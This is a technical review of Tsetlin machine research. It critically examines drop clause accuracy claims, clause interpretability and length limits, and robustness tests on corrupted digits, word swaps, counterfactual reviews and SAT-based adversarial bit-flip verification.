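Since 2023, nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing the same machine trained with and without drop clause. Later papers on Tsetlin machines mostly quote the 75.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a record to beat.

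In *TMComposites*, Granmo (2023) matched drop clause's accuracy in the same year with a different method. He trained four machines separately, scaled their vote sums to a common range and added them up. The machines used three encodings of the images, and the two that shared an encoding examined patches of different sizes (3 × 3 and 4 × 4 pixels). Each machine had 2,000 clauses and reached between 57.0% and 63.5% alone, but together they reached 75.1%. On CIFAR-100, a larger set of machines scored 52.2%, seven points above drop clause.

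In *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*, Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024) extended the team to 22 machines and reached 82.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* still named this as the best Tsetlin machine result on that dataset in July 2025. The same paper puts the expected accuracy of a single convolutional machine at 60–70%, depending on its size.

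Grønningsæter and colleagues also provide an indirect check on drop clause, because they report each machine's accuracy separately and list no drop probability among their settings. One of their machines used input prepared the same way as in Sharma and colleagues' work, with adaptive Gaussian thresholding, which reduces each colour channel to one bit per pixel. With 64,000 clauses, it averaged 70.2% accuracy over the last 25 epochs. Sharma and colleagues report a similar 69.3% for the standard machine with 60,000 clauses, so their baseline seems fair.

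Another of the 22 machines recorded several brightness levels per colour channel instead of one bit, and it reached 75.4% accuracy. More detailed input raised accuracy about as much as drop clause did. Sharma and colleagues had themselves suggested that one-bit images lose important information. Grønningsæter and colleagues do not report a machine that combines the two improvements, so it is unclear whether the gains would add up.

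The Tsetlin machine record on Fashion-MNIST has risen too. *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (2025) reports 94.68% accuracy, with 8,000 clauses per class and training images that were also flipped, rotated and zoomed.

### Clearer patterns

The evidence for clearer patterns consists of heatmaps. For text, Sharma and colleagues took a sentence from MR, "A waste of fearless purity in the acting craft", and collected the clauses that matched it. They highlighted the 100 negated words that occurred most often in those clauses. With drop clause, these included NOT *witty*, NOT *graceful*, NOT *terrific* and NOT *honest*, which fit a negative review. They write that without drop clause, the literals "do not make sense".

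They picked the sentence at random, but only from those that the drop clause machine classified correctly and the standard machine did not. An example chosen this way is bound to make the standard machine look worse. A sentence that both machines got right, or that only the standard machine got right, would have been a fairer test.

Even the good literals are weak evidence. NOT *witty* is true of every review that does not use the word, including most favourable ones. A clause must combine many such absences to be informative, which makes it long. A human reader would probably notice the word *waste* first in this sentence.

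For images, the authors took the clauses with the largest weights for a class and drew each as a small patch, with 1 for a pixel that must be on, −1 for one that must be off and 0 for one the clause ignores. They applied these patches to a CIFAR-10 photograph wherever the clauses were valid and added up the results. The preprint describes the heatmap from drop clause as capturing the object "with slightly more precision", and the AAAI paper omits "slightly". The preprint's appendix has a few more examples of both kinds, but neither version includes a numerical measure, such as the share of the heatmap that falls on the object, or a test with readers.

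Heatmaps are also unsuited to detecting redundancy because they add up many clauses, so ten copies of one rule can produce the same picture as ten different rules. The authors conclude from the heatmaps that drop clause "reduces redundancy and induces diversity", but they would have had to compare the clauses with one another to establish this.

The title of the 2021 preprint refers to enhancing "Performance, Interpretability and Robustness", while the title of the AAAI paper refers to "Performance, Robustness and Pattern Recognition Capabilities". The heading of the section on heatmaps changed in the same way. The authors do not explain the change, but the new wording fits the evidence better, because nobody had tested whether people understood the clauses more easily.

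### Long clauses

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that image clauses can be "quite long, containing numerous pixels", and hard for people to interpret. In the preprint's example, the patches measure 8 × 8 pixels with three bits per pixel, so a clause can impose up to 192 conditions on the pixels alone. They suggest standard methods for simplifying Boolean expressions. These could shorten the part of a clause that describes the patch's position, where one condition may imply another, but not a list of conditions on separate pixels, because none of those is redundant.

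In 2023, Abeyrathna and colleagues including Sharma, Granmo and Jiao addressed the problem directly by limiting clause size. When a clause has more literals than the limit allows, Type I feedback treats it as if it did not match the input, so the clause loses literals until it is short enough. Type II feedback stays the same, so a clause can exceed the limit for a while.

They measured the average number of literals per clause along with accuracy, taking the best epoch of the worst of five runs:

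| Dataset | No limit: accuracy (literals) | Best limit: accuracy (literals) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 85.8 (96.24) | 93.2 (1.12) |
| IMDb | 84.23 (27.02) | 87.73 (4.05) |
| R8 | 95.8 (21.84) | 95.26 (1.41) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.28 (40.3) | 99.33 (13.4) |

On TREC, short clauses did better than drop clause, which reached 90.5%. On R8, short clauses lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, and drop clause did much better, at 98.94%. Very tight limits on clause length fail on images, because it takes several literals to describe a shape and its position. With a limit of one literal, the convolutional machine scored only 40.94% on MNIST.

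Abeyrathna and colleagues also had a person judge whether clauses were recognisable, using a version of the machine that sorts handwritten zeros and ones without labels. With a limit of 1,200 literals, the share of recognisable for-clauses rose from 86.5% to 88.8%, and that of against-clauses from 33.6% to 39.1%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so this test only weakly supports the claim of better readability. The drop in clause length is much more convincing evidence. For a class of football articles, the limited machine produced clauses of two or three literals, while two of the standard machine's clauses had about 330.

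Sharma and colleagues give no clause lengths, so it is not known whether drop clause makes rules shorter or longer. Abeyrathna and colleagues found that larger machines learn longer clauses. On MNIST, the average rose from 4 literals with 250 clauses to 47.7 with 8,000. Clause length is therefore worth checking when adding clauses to make up for a high p. TMU offers both drop clause and a limit on clause size, so a user can try them together.

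## Testing robustness to corrupted, misleading and adversarial inputs

A classifier that does well on clean test data can still go wrong in use, for quite different reasons. Researchers test for each of these problems separately:

| Problem | Example with film reviews |
|---|---|
| Wrong training labels | Some favourable reviews in the training set carry the label "unfavourable" |
| Random corruption of inputs | A new review contains a typing error or an unusual synonym |
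| Misleading correlations | Most training reviews that name a certain director are favourable, so the name itself counts as praise |
| Adversarial changes | Someone searches for the one extra word that reverses the verdict |

A model that copes with one problem may not cope with another. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) found that three neural networks trained to withstand adversarial changes made more than twice as many errors on randomly corrupted digits as an ordinary network. Sharma and colleagues tested drop clause only against random corruption and state that they did not test adversarial robustness. The evidence on the other three problems comes from Tsetlin machines without drop clause.

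### Wrong training labels

Granmo tested the standard machine on wrong labels in 2018. The data had twelve true-or-false inputs. Ten were random, and the correct label was the XOR of the other two. Granmo inverted 40% of the labels, trained on 5,000 examples and measured accuracy against the correct labels. Over 100 runs, a machine with 20 clauses averaged 99.3%, a neural network 95.4% and a support vector machine 58.0%.

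The task is easier than 40% wrong labels might suggest, because the two relevant inputs have only four combinations. About 1,250 training examples share each combination, roughly 750 with the right label and 500 with the wrong one. Each automaton moves in small steps, so the majority wins in the long run. It is harder to ignore the ten random inputs, which the support vector machine failed to do. When errors are systematic, the majority itself can be wrong, as it would be if annotators labelled every sarcastic review as favourable.

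Thambawita and colleagues use the same task, with the same number of clauses and the same T and s, as the introductory example for torchtsetlin. Their machine also recovers the XOR rule despite 40% wrong labels and prints it in readable form.

Wrong labels do leave a trace in the votes. In experiments on a single pattern, *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* found that the vote sum settled at a lower level when more of the labels were wrong. The update formulas explain why. If a share δ of the labels is wrong, feedback raises the vote sum at a rate proportional to (1 − δ)(T − v) and lowers it at a rate proportional to δ(T + v). The two rates are equal at

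v = (1 − 2δ)T.

With T = 15 and 40% wrong labels, v would settle near 3 instead of 15, so the machine would still give the right answer, but with a much smaller majority. This estimate assumes that an update moves the vote equally far in either direction, which is only roughly true.

### Corrupted digits

MNIST-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, rotation, fog and superimposed zigzags, to the MNIST test images. Mu and Gilmer set the strength of each so that models make mistakes but people can still read the digit. Sharma and colleagues trained on clean images only. They then corrupted each test image with probability 0.5, using one of the 15 corruptions chosen at random.

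Because half of the test images were clean, the published accuracies understate the damage. The accuracy on corrupted images alone is about twice the mixed accuracy minus the clean accuracy. For the standard machine, that is 2 × 88.12 − 99.3 = 76.9%. The last row of the table adds an ordinary convolutional network from Mu and Gilmer's paper, a comparison that Sharma and colleagues do not make:

| Model | Clean | Half corrupted | Fall (points) | Corrupted only |
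|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard machine | 99.3 | 88.12 | 11.18 | 76.9 (derived) |
| Drop clause | 99.45 | 91.75 | 7.7 | 84.1 (derived) |
| Binarised neural network | 98.25 | 85.5 | 12.75 | 72.8 (derived) |
| Convolutional network | 99.22 | 94.95 (derived) | 4.27 | 90.7 |

Drop clause removed about 31% of the standard machine's errors on corrupted images. This is the best evidence that it improves robustness, because the two machines were almost equally accurate on clean digits. Sampling error doesn't explain the 3.6-point difference in mixed accuracy, since with 10,000 test images each machine's figure has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

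Sharma and colleagues give a single figure for each model, so it is less clear how much the result would vary from one training run to the next. *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* (Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial check. It reports the standard machine's accuracy with 25%, 50% and 75% of the images corrupted, at the settings used in the drop clause paper. The figures are 92.5%, 88.1% and 81.2%, which imply accuracies of 72.1%, 76.9% and 75.2% on the corrupted images alone. These three accuracies should be equal, but they differ by up to almost five points. That is more than sampling error would normally produce, so something else varied between the tests. The seven-point gain from drop clause is only slightly larger than this spread.

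The binarised network is a weak baseline because it has no convolutional layers, whereas the Tsetlin machines here use convolution, which should help when a digit is shifted or distorted. The ordinary convolutional network does clearly better than drop clause, with 9.3% errors on corrupted images compared with about 16%. (Mu and Gilmer's published average for it, 91.21%, includes the clean images.) The convolutional network scores 56.3% on shifted digits and 67.2% on images reduced to their edges, but above 91% on each of the other 13 corruptions. Sharma and colleagues do not report results for each corruption, so drop clause might help a little with all of them or a great deal with a few.

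When the corruptions are known in advance, training on them is a better remedy. When Mu and Gilmer trained the convolutional network further on corrupted images of every kind, its average accuracy on the benchmark rose to 97.6%. But the improvement hardly carried over to new corruptions, since training on all but one of 31 kinds raised accuracy on the missing kind only from 90.4% to 91.7% on average. Drop clause uses no corrupted images in training, so its gain does not depend on predicting which corruptions will occur.

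### Swapped words

For text, Sharma and colleagues altered the test sentences of MR, the smaller film-review dataset. They selected each sentence with probability 0.5, picked one of its words at random and replaced it with the nearest word in GloVe, a set of word vectors based on which words occur together. In their example, *magnificent* becomes *splendid*. Such a swap changes two input features, one for the original word and one for its replacement.

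| Model | Original | With swaps | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard machine | 75.14 | 73.12 | 2.02 |
| Drop clause | 78.67 | 77.12 | 1.55 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 77.68 | 75.85 | 1.83 |

The text of the paper gives the fall for drop clause as 1.45 points, but the accuracies in its table give 1.55.

These differences are too small to support a claim about robustness. MR has 10,662 reviews, and the paper does not state how many were used for testing. Even if all of them were, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. If a third were used, the error would be 0.7 points, and the 0.47-point difference between the two Tsetlin machines would equal about 17 sentences. The falls are somewhat more precise than the accuracies because the same sentences are scored before and after the swaps. Drop clause leads by 4.0 points on the altered sentences, but it already led by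 3.5 on the originals.

The test is also mild, since many of the swaps almost certainly replace words that carry no sentiment. Others may reverse the sentiment they are meant to preserve, because GloVe often places antonyms close together, as they occur in similar sentences. Replacing *good* with *bad* should change the predicted sentiment, but the test would count the change as an error.

### Noise and strict clauses

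A clause fails to match an input if even one of its literals is false. Suppose noise flips each feature independently with probability 1%. A clause with 40 literals then has a 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, chance of still matching an input that it matched before. With 13 literals, the chance is 88%. Noise should therefore do more harm when clauses are long, unless other clauses make up for those that no longer match.

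*Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* proposes to relax the rule that every literal in a clause must match. A clause starts with a fixed number of votes and loses one for each literal that fails. For example, a clause that starts with 50 votes and has 100 literals still casts 35 votes when 15 of the literals fail.

The evidence comes from a recommendation task first used by Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2025), in *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep*. They introduce the graph Tsetlin machine, whose input is a network of linked nodes. When part of a clause matches one node, it sends a message to the neighbouring nodes, and later parts of the clause can include that message as a literal. In the recommendation task, the nodes stand for customers, products and product categories from Amazon data, to which the researchers added noise at six levels. Accuracy in per cent at three of them was:

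| Model | Noise 0.005 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard machine | 76.73 | 49.48 | 20.13 |
| Graph Tsetlin machine | 98.73 | 89.85 | 78.73 |
| Graph convolutional network | 99.52 | 91.11 | 83.45 |
| Fuzzy-pattern machine | 99.64 | 91.56 | 85.22 |

The first three rows come from the May 2026 revision of the graph machine paper. *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine*, which appeared in August 2025, quoted 66.23% for the neural network at the highest noise level, 12 points behind the graph machine. With the revised figures, the network is ahead of the graph machine at all six noise levels, and the fuzzy machine's lead over the network shrinks from 19 points to less than 2.

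The standard machine is 22 points behind the graph machine even at the lowest noise level, so the way it receives the data is probably part of the problem. Strict clauses alone therefore cannot explain its collapse at higher noise levels, especially since the graph machine's clauses are strict too.

### Misleading correlations

A misleading correlation is present in the data, so adding more data of the same kind does not remove it. Yadav, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Interpretable Text Classification against Spurious Correlations Using AND-rules with Negation*, used s, the specificity setting, to address this problem. They used IMDb reviews in which crowd workers had reversed the verdict with as few edits as possible. A classifier that relies on words like *boring* should change its answer, while one that relies on *credits* or *plot* will not.

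They trained on 1,707 original reviews and tested on 488 rewritten ones. Accuracy was 72.1% at s = 2 and fell with every increase in s, to 65.5% at s = 10 and 54.3% at s = 50, which is little better than guessing.

The learning rule is one reason for this. At s = 2, Type I feedback leads a clause to match about half of the examples. Hardly any word that conveys an opinion occurs in half of all reviews, so the clause has to consist mostly of negated literals, such as NOT *friendly*. At s = 20, a clause needs to match only one review in twenty, so it can include unnegated words such as *ending* or *credits*.

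In one of the paper's examples, a negative review that calls a film boring and blasphemous activates five clauses for the negative class and one for the positive class. After the review is rewritten to include *fascinating* and *soulful*, it activates two negative clauses and three positive ones. Clauses that require the new words to be absent no longer activate.

Yadav and colleagues also counted the words that they themselves judged misleading among the 50 with the highest scores for each class. For the negative class, the number fell from 20 at s = 20 to 11 at s = 2, though *money* still counted towards a negative verdict at s = 2. For the positive class, the number fell from 18 to 9, but the published counts for that class at s = 20 add up to 40 words instead of 50.

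The next table compares models trained on the 1,707 original reviews. ELMo is a pretrained language model, like BERT.

| Model | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 5.2 |
| Tsetlin machine, s = 2 | 84.3 | 72.1 | 12.2 |
| ELMo | 81.9 | 66.7 | 15.2 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 23.6 |
| Support vector machine | 80.0 | 51.0 | 29.0 |
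| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 27.6 |

The Tsetlin machine comes second, well behind BERT. Its lead over ELMo is about 26 of the 488 reviews, and the authors chose s = 2 because that value gave the best results on these same reviews. They also used GloVe to extend the machine's word features, which could account for part of its lead over the simpler models, but not for the effect of s, because the other settings stayed the same. Training on 19,000 original reviews instead of 1,707 raised its accuracy to 87.9% on original reviews, but only to 72.5% on rewritten ones.

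A drawback of low s is that adding the rewritten reviews to the training data helped the Tsetlin machine far less than it helped most of the other models. On Yelp reviews, for example, the machine scored 82.5% when trained on the originals alone, second only to BERT. Adding the rewritten reviews raised its score to 85.7%, but every other model then scored higher. Low s is therefore most useful when no rewritten reviews are available for training.

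### Searching for adversarial changes

Random corruption is a poor guide to what a determined adversary could do, because the few harmful changes may be very hard to hit by chance. Przybysz and colleagues, whose co-authors include Granmo and Sharma, search for them systematically. They call a machine ε-robust on an input if no change of up to ε bits alters its output. To check this, they write the question as one logical formula, which requires that

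1. each clause has a variable that is true exactly when all of the clause's literals are true;
2. a chain of further variables counts the votes for and against, and so determines the output;
3. each input bit has a variable that says whether to flip it, and at most ε of these are true;
4. the output differs from the original one.

A SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for harmful flips. Any solution it finds lists such flips. If it proves that there is no solution, the machine is certain to withstand every change of that size on that input.

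Under the four film-review clauses, "A witty and moving film" gets two votes for and none against, so v = 2. Adding *dull* turns off "*witty* AND NOT *dull*" and leaves v = 1. Adding *waste* instead turns off "*moving* AND NOT *waste*" and activates the clause *waste*, so v = 0, which still counts as favourable. Removing *witty* or *moving* leaves v = 1. No single flip therefore changes the verdict on this review, but adding both *dull* and *waste* brings v to −1 and reverses it.

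For real data, the number of combinations is enormous. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and there are about 2.4 trillion ways to flip exactly five of them. Przybysz and colleagues gave the solver 300 seconds per case. They tested three machines without convolution on 200 images, 20 of each digit. The table gives the number of cases proved robust out of the number solved in time:

| Flips allowed | 500 clauses | 1,000 clauses | 2,000 clauses |
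|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 of 200 | 184 of 200 | 184 of 200 |
| 3 | 45 of 162 | 29 of 57 | 5 of 7 |
| 5 | 0 of 124 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 0 |

Flipping a single well-chosen pixel can change the output in 8% to 14.5% of cases, for machines with 97% to 98% test accuracy. Flipping five well-chosen pixels could change the output in every solved case.

The time-outs make the lower rows hard to interpret. With three flips, the smallest machine passed 45 cases, failed 117 and ran out of time on 38, so its true pass rate is between 22.5% and 41.5%. The largest machine passed five out of seven, which is too few cases for a meaningful percentage. The solver finished none of that machine's cases with five flips, but if the images were the same throughout, at least 16 of the 200 must be failures because one flip was already enough to change their classification.

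On MNIST, the full classifier picks the digit with the highest vote sum, but the study checks each digit's machine separately. If a flip lowers the vote sum for "3" from 1 to −1, the test records a failure, even if every other digit is at −10 and the classifier still outputs "3". If "3" stays positive but "8" overtakes it, the classifier is wrong and the test would not record the error. The pass rates could therefore be too low or too high for the classifier as a whole.

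Przybysz and colleagues compare their results with published ones for a binarised neural network, on a version of MNIST with photographs as backgrounds. With one flip, the Tsetlin machine withstood 145 of 200 cases and the network 138 of the 191 solved. With three flips, the figures were 14 of 116 and 20 of 107, and with five, 0 of 34 and 3 of 104. The Tsetlin machine was more accurate (81.56% compared with 70%), but these results don't show that it was more robust to adversarial inputs. The researchers could not rerun the network because its code was unavailable, and the two experiments used different hardware, which affects how many cases finish in time.

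The study does not report a test of drop clause. A full-size test would be hard to run because the solver had trouble with 2,000 clauses, and the drop clause experiment on MNIST used 8,000. The formula also gives every clause one vote, so it would need to be extended to handle the weighted clauses that Sharma and colleagues used on text.

Przybysz and colleagues checked on IMDb whether low s also helps against adversarial changes. They trained one machine with s = 2 and another with s = 20, and tested them on 100 reviews that both classified correctly. One flip here means adding or removing one of 5,000 words.

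| Flips allowed | s = 2 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 of 100 | 36 of 98 |
| 3 | 17 of 83 | 0 of 54 |
| 5 | 8 of 83 | 0 of 49 |

With one flip, the time-outs make little difference, because the machine with s = 20 would be robust on only 38 reviews even if both unsolved cases were robust. The result agrees with that of Yadav and colleagues, although they tested rewritten reviews rather than single words changed by an adversary. The machine with s = 2 also had shorter clauses (173 literals on average, compared with 225) and higher test accuracy (82.53%, compared with 76.65%), so negated literals may not fully explain its greater robustness. Even at s = 2, flipping one word could change the classification of 44 of the 100 reviews.
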